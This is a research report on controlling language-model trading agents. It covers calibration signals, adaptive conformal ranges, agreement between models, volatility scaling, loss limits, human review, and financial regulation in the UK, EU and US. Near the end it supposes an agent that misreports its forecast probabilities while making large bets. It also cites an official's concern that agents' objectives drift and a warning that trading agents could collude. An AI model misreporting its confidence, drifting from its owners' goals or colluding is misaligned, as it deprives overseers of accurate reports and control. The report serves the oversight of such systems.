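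Sanderink tested warning signals for a conventional model that ranked up to 100 American shares linked to AI, in a simulation covering 2016 to early 2025. Each signal's score was how often it was stronger on a randomly chosen bad day than on a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. The model's own uncertainty scored about 55%, and a rule based on the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, scored 45%. A signal based on how well the model's recent rankings had matched actual returns scored 72%. Unlike the proof, these scores depend on one group of shares and one model, whose forecasts missed their own accuracy target in the last 14 months.

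### Intervals that widen after errors

Another method, conformal prediction, uses a record of any forecaster's past errors to correct the margin of error on its next forecast. If 90% of those errors were smaller than 2 percentage points, the method puts a range of 2 points either side of the forecast. This range should contain about 90% of outcomes as long as future errors resemble past ones, but a regime shift changes the pattern of errors.

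Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, added a correction. The method tracks a working miss rate, which starts at the target of 10%, and updates it after every outcome:

new rate = old rate + step × (10% − miss),

where "miss" is 100% if the outcome fell outside the range and 0% if it fell inside. With their step of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 points and a hit raises it by 0.05. A lower working rate means a wider range, so one miss widens the range and nine hits undo the change.

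Gibbs and Candès prove that the actual miss rate approaches the target in the long run, however the market behaves. After T days, the gap between them is at most (0.9 + step)/(step × T). With a step of 0.005, the gap could be as large as 72 percentage points after 250 trading days and 7 points after ten years. The guarantee therefore gives almost no protection in the first year after a shift, although the actual gap is usually much smaller.

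The delay can be long in practice too. Suppose volatility doubles while the forecaster and its record of errors stay the same. If errors follow a bell curve, the 90% range misses 41% of outcomes. With the same step, the working rate takes about 70 trading days to fall from 10% to 2%, and the range still misses 24% of outcomes at that point. New errors entering the record would speed this up somewhat. A step ten times as large would react much faster, but three misses in a row would push the working rate below zero. The method then returns an infinitely wide range, and an agent that sized its positions by that range would have to stop trading.

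In simulations for *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), a sudden shift in the average reduced the coverage of fixed 90% ranges to between 81% and 84%, while the adaptive method stayed near 90%. Gibbs and Candès found that their method kept its coverage for volatility forecasts of individual shares, including Fannie Mae in 2008. But they measured coverage over 500-day periods, which can hide several weeks of poor coverage at the start of a crisis.

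Schmitt divided the results by market volatility. Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, forecast the loss that the American stock market should exceed on only 1% of days, a measure that banks call value at risk. From 2018 to 2024, losses exceeded a simple bound based on the previous 500 days 1.83% of the time. Three corrections gave these results:

| Correction | Exceeded, all days | Exceeded, most volatile fifth of days | Average bound |
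|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive method | 1.48% | 2.29% | 4.57% |
| More weight on recent errors | 0.86% | 1.14% | 4.93% |
| More weight on recent errors in similar markets | 0.63% | 0.86% | 5.21% |

The adaptive method did worst in turbulent markets because it widens the bound only after losses have exceeded it. The most volatile fifth has only about 350 days, so the three figures represent eight, four and three bad days. The order was the same on average across 16 portfolios, but they all covered the same dates.

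The choice of forecaster mattered more than the correction. When Schmitt started from a standard model that updates its volatility estimate, every correction kept the rate in the most volatile fifth below 0.6%. Wider bounds also mean smaller positions for an agent that sizes them to keep the bounded loss constant. Such an agent would hold about 30% less with a bound of 4.93% than with the uncorrected bound, which averaged 3.41%.

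A trader also needs to know which side of a predicted range the misses fall on. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) points out that an ordinary two-sided range comes with no separate guarantee about large losses. All the outcomes that fall outside a 90% range could be on the losing side.

### Agreement between models

Some designs give more weight to information when several models agree on it. In TrustTrade (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026), language models separately write reports on a company's accounts, market data, news and investor sentiment. Software breaks the reports into claims and groups those with similar wording and numbers. If two of three reports put sales growth at 12% and the third puts it at 20%, two-thirds of the reports support the 12% claim. A group's score combines this support with the similarity of its claims, and claims with low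 scores get less weight in the trading decision.

The researchers tested this on Apple, Google and Nvidia in the first quarter of 2024. Adding the agreement step raised the average return from about 10% to 26% and the maximum drawdown from about 3% to 8%. Taking positions 2.6 times as large would have had almost the same effect on both, so the result does not show that agreement improved the agent's judgement. Grok-4, one of the models used, came out in 2025, so its training data may have included those prices. The full system also did well in a real-time test in early 2026, but that test covered the same three shares and lasted only seven weeks.

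Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models make the same mistakes. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models the same search results and asked them to settle 1,189 prediction-market questions about past events. A majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

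When all three models agreed, they were right on 88% of questions, compared with 58% when they split, so disagreement was a useful warning. But 114 of the 203 errors were in unanimous answers, and a check for disagreement would have missed all 114. In one case, the models were asked whether the S&P 500 had passed 6,699.99 in 2025. It had, but the search results contained only old forecasts, so all three said no. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to 76%, partly because some gave up correct answers.

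To estimate how much information such a group provides, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language models judge other AI systems' answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. By the same formula, Kota's three models, with an average correlation of 0.60, were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among more accurate models, much as Ross and colleagues did for simulated trades.

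Some estimates of this overlap are too high. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecast errors on 568 questions and describes the models as effectively "a single oracle with noise". Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so their errors would correlate even if their forecasts were independent. If half the events happened, two forecasters who guessed independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, would have errors that correlate at about 0.86. Spiro's figure is therefore not evidence that the models forecast alike.

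Combining models can still help if they differ enough. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 questions. Removing Grok 4, which was only the third most accurate model on its own, lowered the combination's score by 1.7 points on a scale where 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar.

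In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found pairs of weaker models that matched or beat the strongest model in 11 of 16 groups. Each group had about 70 pairs, so some of these successes may be luck. Adding more models did not consistently help.

These gains in average accuracy may not protect an agent against a regime shift. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues concede that their filter can suppress a correct minority view, especially when markets change quickly. The filter could therefore remove the first report of a shift, which may come from only one source. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a system with 21 portfolio-building agents, warns that shared errors could turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". It suggests mixing models from different developers and adding methods that don't use a language model.

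### Scaling positions to volatility

A limit outside the model works even when every forecast is wrong. One common rule sets the position, as a share of the account, to a target volatility divided by the asset's recent volatility. With a target of 15%, an agent would invest its whole account in a fund with a volatility of 15%, and half if the volatility rose to 30%. Applying this rule to every order would have corrected the clearest fault in the DXAP fleet, whose agents used the same leverage in calm and volatile assets.

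Devanathan, Rueter and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Asset Adaptive Leveraged Volatility Control*, simulated this on an S&P 500 fund from June 2000 to the end of 2024, with trading costs and a maximum position of 150% of the account:

| | Fund alone | Simple scaling | Scaling with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 7.8% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| Volatility | 19.1% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
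| Maximum drawdown | 55.3% | 38.6% | 37.1% |

Much of the improvement in drawdown comes from holding less of the fund. Holding a constant 78% in the fund would have produced about the same volatility as simple scaling and, by a rough calculation, a maximum drawdown of about 45%. The feedback version also adjusts the position when the account's own volatility misses the target. It did best, but it needed about 12 times as much trading.

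Simple scaling reacts slowly because Devanathan and colleagues estimate volatility with a half-life of 126 trading days, so a return from six months ago counts half as much as today's. If volatility doubled from 15% to 30%, the rule would cut a 100% position only to about 87% after a month and 63% after six months, when the right position is 50%. With a shorter half-life, the rule would react faster but trade more on noise.

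The evidence that scaling improves returns is weaker than the evidence that it controls risk. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026) tested a related rule on the S&P 500 from 2000 to January 2026. The rule raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.335 to 0.407, but most of the gain came between 2000 and 2004. The paper also cites research showing that such gains generally disappear when investors apply the rule in real time.

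Scaling can even add risk before a crash. At a volatility of 10%, the rule above invests 150% of the account, so a sudden 10% fall costs 15% of the account. An operator therefore also needs a fixed cap on leverage, low enough for the account to survive a crash that starts in a calm market.

### Stopping after losses

A loss limit closes an agent's positions once the account has fallen by a set amount. It needs no forecast, but it is a poor test of whether the agent still has an edge. If returns follow a bell curve, an agent with a volatility of 16% a year and a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has about a 37% chance of losing 10% of its starting balance at some point in the first year. An agent with the same volatility and no edge has a 54% chance. A 10% limit would therefore stop many good agents in that year and leave almost half of those with no edge running.

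Sanderink tested a more selective rule, which stopped trading when the model's recent rankings had been poor and also trimmed the most uncertain positions. The rule kept the strategy out of the market 47% of the time. It reduced the maximum drawdown in crises only from 7.4% to 6.7%, and it lowered the Sharpe ratio over the whole simulation from 2.73 to 1.88. Stopping when the VIX was high would have shut the strategy down in three profitable periods, in 2019 and both halves of 2023.

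A stop that sold everything near the low of March 2020 would have made a temporary loss permanent unless the agent bought back quickly, which the agents in Wang's backtest did not do. A loss limit also does not guarantee the sale price. If a share closes at $100 and opens at $80 after bad news, an order to sell at $90 will get about $80. An operator can reduce these costs by cutting positions in stages, but will lose more if prices keep falling.

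A loss limit is still useful despite these drawbacks because it protects against unforeseen faults, including runaway software. An operator can set it well beyond ordinary losses so that it rarely interrupts a working agent.

### Human approval

There is very little direct evidence on whether human reviewers catch an agent's bad trades. Dixon gives a hypothetical example in which approval cuts unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20. At Knight Capital, staff overlooked emailed warnings, but the emails were not designed as alerts.

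Kota's results show which questions might be worth sending to a person. All three models agreed with high average confidence on 47% of questions, and they were right on 97.9% of these. On the other 626 questions, the majority vote was right 69% of the time, so human reviewers would have to do better than that to improve the results. Kota did not measure how accurate people would be. Kota set the confidence threshold using the same questions, so accuracy on new ones may be slightly lower than 97.9%.

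Human reviewers may not add much if the model is already the better forecaster. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a tournament on new business ventures, combining the best human's predictions with the best model's gave a worse result than the model alone. But that test merged two sets of predictions, and a reviewer who only looks for obvious errors has an easier job. Using another model as the reviewer may not help either. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding a "risk manager" stage to their agents.

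A firm could test how well its reviewers catch faulty orders by secretly adding some to the queue, with the execution system set to block them. If 20 of 1,000 orders were faulty, and reviewers caught 80% of these but also rejected 5% of the good ones, they would stop 16 faulty orders and 49 good ones. The firm would also need to record how far prices moved while orders waited for review. People can't practically approve every order from an agent that trades every five minutes, so they would have to approve its limits and review exceptions.

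### Which failures each method catches

| Failure | Methods that help | Methods that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One overconfident answer | Tempering; comparison with other models | Volatility scaling, though a cap limits the stake |
| A sudden rise in volatility | Volatility scaling and adaptive ranges, after a delay | Agreement between models |
| False news that every model believes | Position caps and loss limits, which reduce the damage | Tempering, if the news persists; agreement |
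| A slow loss of the agent's edge | Comparing forecasts with outcomes | Entropy; volatility scaling; often adaptive ranges |
| Faulty order software | Hard limits at the point where orders leave the firm | Every check on the forecast |

The slow loss of an edge is the hardest failure to stop. An agent whose expected return has fallen to zero can still have accurate forecast ranges, steady volatility and forecasts that match those of several other models. Comparing its forecasts with outcomes can take years to reveal the problem. Until then, the main protection is a small stake, which also reduces the profit if the agent is right.

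## Surveys of firms and the rules that supervisors apply

Some firms voluntarily keep stakes small and set hard limits to protect their accounts, and in some markets the law requires these measures. Most of the rules are designed to stop faulty orders, however, and few would reveal that an agent's forecasts had slowly become worse.

### How many firms let agents trade

The best evidence on use is a British survey from October 2026, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Bank ran it jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, but only 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents:

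| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, except where a person must approve | 22% | 23 |
| Start and complete actions with little live human involvement | 2% | 2 |

A firm that uses several kinds of agent counts in several rows.

The most common agents help with office work and coding. No more than 9% of firms, or about nine, had agents that execute trades or planned to introduce them within a year. The figure was also at most 9% for agents that start payments and for agents that approve outcomes for customers.

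The share among firms that trade heavily could be much higher, because the sample also includes insurers and other firms that may trade little. If 30 of the 105 were active traders and all nine were among them, the share would be 30%. A count of firms also gives a small lender the same weight as a global bank. Lewis Silkin reports that the ten largest users had 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of the most important ones, so a decision by one of them could affect a market while barely changing the percentages.

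JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater still do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Algorithms may still choose some trades at these firms, because a firm may not think of an algorithm that forecasts prices with machine learning as an "agent". Nearly all the algorithms in the AFM's sample of high-frequency firms already used machine learning in this way.

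Different definitions probably also explain much of the gap between Britain and Hong Kong, where only 13% of financial institutions had adopted agents and another 56% planned to. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*, a news report on the Hong Kong survey, says firms there had prioritised internal work such as back-office processing, identity checks and risk management. The survey also began in January 2026, so some of its answers are older than the British ones.

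Individuals can go further than most firms in letting AI trade for them. Since 2025 the American broker Alpaca has offered software that lets a language model place orders in a customer's account. But other institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

### Checks before and after launch

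British firms check AI systems more thoroughly before launch than afterwards. In the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half periodic reviews. An approval process before launch can catch a bad prompt or a missing limit, but not belief drift, which by definition develops later.

Firms also know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for in-house systems, compared with 24% for bought ones. For the most important outside systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. A supplier can vouch for its security and perhaps for its model's average performance, but it can't know whether one customer's agent, with that customer's prompt and notes, is overconfident about bank shares. The supplier can also change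 the model, which may shift an agent's forecasts, as happened in the inflation experiments. A contract that requires notice of updates would help a firm find the cause of such a shift.

### What the main rules require

| Rule | Main requirement | Faulty order | Belief that slowly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Checks on every order before it reaches an exchange | Usually stops it | Misses it, but limits exposure |
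| EU algorithmic-trading rules | Testing, order limits, live monitoring and a kill function | Usually stops it | Might find it at a yearly review |
| US model-risk guidance for banks | Validation and comparison of results with outcomes | Not designed for this | Could find it, but excludes language models |
| UK senior managers' duties | Reasonable steps to understand and control risks | Depends on the firm's controls | Depends on what the firm measures |

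The American market access rule dates from 2010 and applies to brokers that connect to stock exchanges. Before orders are sent, a broker's software must reject any that would breach a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker must control these checks itself and review them every year. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, whose account limit was not connected to its order software.

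The rule applies in the same way whether a person, an old piece of code or a language model produced the order. For the same reason, it doesn't stop orders based on a bad forecast. The overconfident agent in the Kelly example lost most of its money through 100 oversized bets. If those bets had been share purchases, each order would have had a normal price, an affordable size and no duplicate, so the broker's checks would have passed all 100.

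Rules on borrowing would do more to contain such an agent. American investors can generally borrow no more than half the price of the shares they buy, which limits their initial leverage to two times. Agents in the DXAP fleet typically used five times leverage on crypto futures. The Terminal Pro agents bought memecoins directly on a blockchain, with no stockbroker to check their orders. Two of the best-documented fleets therefore operated largely outside this kind of protection.

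### Testing and kill functions in the European Union

EU rules that took effect in 2018 cover investment firms whose computers decide details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. A firm whose language-model agent sends its own orders fits that description. Firms must test an algorithm before using it and after any substantial update, to check that it behaves as intended and keeps working in stressed markets. Britain kept a version of these rules after leaving the EU.

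While the algorithm is running, the firm must limit the price, value and volume of the algorithm's orders and monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel every unexecuted order. These controls directly address the failures at Knight.

A kill function cancels an agent's open orders but does not close the positions the agent already holds, so the firm needs a separate plan for reducing them. Suppose an agent has put up $10,000 in margin to hold $50,000 of futures because it wrongly expects prices to rise. Cancelling its open orders leaves the whole $50,000 position in place. If one of those orders was a stop-loss, the account may be at greater risk than before.

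The testing rule also has a gap, because it depends on someone noticing an update. AllPath's paper account accumulated 141 lessons, which could make the agent trade differently, for instance by buying more readily after prices fall, even if its code stayed the same. A cautious firm might treat a large change in an agent's notes as a substantial update, but another could reasonably read the rule as covering only software. A supplier might also change a hosted model without telling the firm.

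The required stress tests mostly measure capacity. A firm must show that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. An agent could pass these tests even if its trades depend on bonds rising when shares fall. To test for that, the firm would have to design a different test, such as running the agent on simulated prices in which the correlation between bonds and shares changes.

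The yearly review is the part of the EU rules most likely to expose a deteriorating belief. Firms must assess and validate their trading systems and algorithms, and a careful reviewer could compare the year's forecasts with what happened. But the rules don't specifically require that comparison, so a reviewer could also confirm that every limit works without checking the forecasts. ESMA, the EU's markets authority, issued a briefing in February 2026, but its briefings guide supervisors and create no new legal duties.

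The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for trading agents. Its strictest duties fall on "high-risk" uses, which in finance means assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. Trading is not on the list, so the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk duties would make little difference to a trading firm. The Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how the models work, but none requires them to show that a model's forecasts of share prices are well calibrated.

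### American guidance that leaves out language models

Banks have long had guidance on forecasts themselves. In April 2026, three American banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7, with a new version it calls SR 26-2. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), explains the change.

The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It recommends checking that a model is conceptually sound, monitoring it in use and comparing its estimates with what later happened. This comparison, called outcomes analysis, could reveal that a model's forecasts are getting worse. But the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving.

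When a bank combines a statistical model with a language model, the guidance covers only the statistical model. Suppose the statistical model forecasts a share's return, and the language model reads the forecast along with the news and decides how much to buy. If the language model starts to overrule sound forecasts because of its own optimistic notes, the bank could follow the guidance fully and still miss the problem.

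The guidance is mainly intended for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it doesn't apply to hedge funds or people trading from home. Even where it applies, its standards are not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from them.

General law still applies to American firms that use agents. Whatever software it uses, a bank must operate safely, a broker must apply the market access rule, and no firm may manipulate a market. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, told its members in 2024 that its existing rules, including those on supervision, apply to language models. Under these general rules, each firm decides how to test an agent's forecasts. The banking regulators also plan to ask the industry for information about generative and agentic AI, which could lead to more specific rules or guidance.

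### Responsible managers in the United Kingdom

According to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, issued model-risk principles for banks in 2023. The principles apply to any technology, so they do not exclude language models, and they include factors relevant to AI.

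Firms generally like this approach but doubt that their usual methods of validation will still work. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said that validators could no longer depend on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, and suggested more testing, monitoring and limits on results instead.

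The economist Markus Brunnermeier raises the related concern that people may be unable to audit what an agent has learned. Knowledge stored in a model's internal numbers is the hardest to audit. Notes are easier, because a reviewer can read them, delete them and rerun the agent. One DXAP agent cited a deleted strategy in its explanations for weeks, and anyone reading those explanations could have spotted the fault. A reviewer can also score forecasts without knowing how the agent produced them, but a good score in a calm market doesn't show what the agent would do in a regime it hasn't yet encountered. Reading its internal state would be the most direct way to find out. Brunnermeier's argument is therefore strongest for regime shifts, where outside tests have the least data.

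British law deals with this uncertainty partly by making named people responsible. Under the FCA's rules, senior managers must take reasonable steps to control the parts of the business they run. On 24 November 2026 the FCA applied this rule to AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, firms must be able to show that they understand their systems, how much autonomy those systems have, and the controls that manage the risks "in real time and in stress situations". The firm and its managers remain responsible even when a supplier built the agent. Penalties range from fines to bans and prosecution.

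These duties are broad enough to cover an agent's beliefs becoming gradually less accurate. A manager who never compared the agent's forecasts with outcomes would struggle to show that they understood its risks. But the guidance doesn't set a measure of calibration or a schedule for checking it, so a manager may learn what counted as reasonable only after a large loss. The FCA will also assess how agentic products develop over time, which suits gradual change better than a single approval at launch.

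The FCA intends to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The reports could reveal some of the missing cases that make failure rates hard to estimate. Under similar rules, Knight might have told regulators about its 2011 loss from test data before its much larger failure in 2012. The rules could still miss gradual drift, which may never cause an incident that a firm would have to report.

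Some agents come from companies that no financial regulator has supervised before. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports the FCA's warning that a business cannot avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider if its agent, for example, gives financial advice. CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says* reports that the warning came shortly after Meta announced the British launch of its personal agent, Muse, though the FCA named no company. People who write agents to trade only their own savings would normally need no authorisation, and would have to detect any drift themselves.

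### Risks to the whole market

Each of these rules applies to one firm at a time, but the Bank of England also worries about many agents acting together. In *Agents of change*, a June speech, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). If agents respond in the same way to the same trigger, they could make a crisis worse. Breeden was especially concerned that agents' objectives might drift from their original goals. This differs from belief drift, in which an agent may still pursue the profit its owner wants but be wrong about how to earn it.

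When the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November, it judged that agents still had a limited role in the functions the financial system depends on, according to Business Quarter, and wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. It also noted that agents could speed up movements of money and drain liquidity even if each one worked as intended. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which sets out the committee's view, adds that recent incidents illustrate how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

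Those judgements rest on limited evidence about trading, since few firms say they use autonomous agents and the simulated markets were highly artificial. The Bank is trying to improve the evidence through Project Logos, in which language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. It is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. If the researchers changed the prompts and notes separately from the model, they could also test Barton and colleagues' conclusion that the operating layer matters most. The project would be more useful if it also included an unannounced regime shift, which earlier simulations lacked.

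One of the two remedies Breeden suggested investigating is to build public policy goals into agents' objectives. An agent told to help keep prices stable might buy during a panic, but it would still need a rough estimate of what a share was worth. If it believed false commentary, like the agents in Ross and colleagues' simulation, it would push the price towards the wrong value while trying to stabilise it.

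The other is a market-wide stop, which would limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Markets already have stops that depend on price. American exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The five-second pause in 2010 shows that a halt can help a lot when buyers have only withdrawn temporarily.

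A trading halt doesn't correct agents' beliefs, though. American exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, and share prices kept falling until 23 March. Investors were reacting to real news, but agents that shared a false belief might also resume selling as soon as the market reopened. Their operators would have to use the pause to check the source of the belief, reduce positions or switch the agents off.

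A trading halt that applied only to AI agents would leave other traders free to buy. But some of the agents might be buyers, so stopping them could repeat the damage that firms' separate shutdowns did in the flash crash. The exchange would also need to know which orders came from agents. EU transaction reports already identify the algorithm behind an investment decision, but they don't distinguish a language model from a simple formula, and the exchange would need the label on the order before the trade took place.

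Supervisors are also starting to use agents. One FCA system will help monitor about 9,000 smaller firms that report wholesale trades, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). The FCA's wholesale data amount to a billion rows a day. The system is meant to catch market abuse, though similar data could show many firms buying the same asset at once. A supervisor could see from trades that 50 agents had sold a share, but would need their forecasts and prompts to tell whether they had found the same good reason or made the same mistake.

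### Are new rules needed?

Firms and several senior officials think the existing approach is enough for now. Most participants in the Bank's roundtables saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, and complained that differences between countries' rules already raise costs. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, argued in November that people have always faced the problem of delegating to someone whose aims may differ from theirs. He warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*), but he did not call for new regulation.

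Supervisors have a good practical reason to write rules that don't depend on the technology a firm uses. A limit on order size doesn't become outdated when a new model appears, and a firm can't escape it by arguing about what counts as AI. The American guidance shows the danger of writing rules around specific technologies, because it excludes generative and agentic AI by name and so doesn't cover the newest systems.

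Others doubt that the current rules are sufficient. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, said in July that the regulator would need greater authority to keep pace with AI, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). In October the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs that the priority was to use existing powers fully, though the boundary between regulated advice and general information might eventually have to move. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. In the June speech, however, Breeden said that regulators should keep asking whether technology-neutral rules remain sufficient, because those rules were not designed for autonomous agents and people cannot realistically approve every action an agent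 takes.

International bodies have so far favoured shared practices over new laws. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption that cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incidents, according to Business Quarter.

For faulty orders, the technology-neutral side has the better case, because existing controls work on any order. The main task is to make sure that firms connect them. The rules leave a gap for an agent's beliefs, because none of those described here explicitly requires a firm to record the agent's forecasts and score them against outcomes. Regulators could close this gap without an AI-specific law by applying the same duty to every automated forecaster, including statistical ones. Firms would also need to keep the model version, prompt and notes behind each trade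 so that a reviewer could replay a bad decision.

Such records could reveal overconfidence sooner than profits would. Suppose an agent forecasts a 60% chance each morning that a share will rise that day, but the true chance has dropped to 52%. A reviewer using the usual 5% significance test would need about 235 independent forecasts, or 11 months of trading days, for an 80% chance of detecting the problem. A yearly review could therefore often find it, whereas the loss of a good strategy's edge typically takes more than two years to show in its returns.

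The benefit would be much smaller for agents that forecast over long periods, because 235 forecasts at one a month would take almost 20 years. An agent that covers many shares would produce them faster, but shares tend to rise and fall together, so the forecasts would not be independent. A firm would also have to check that the agent's trades matched its stated probabilities, because an agent could report 50% every time and still make large bets.
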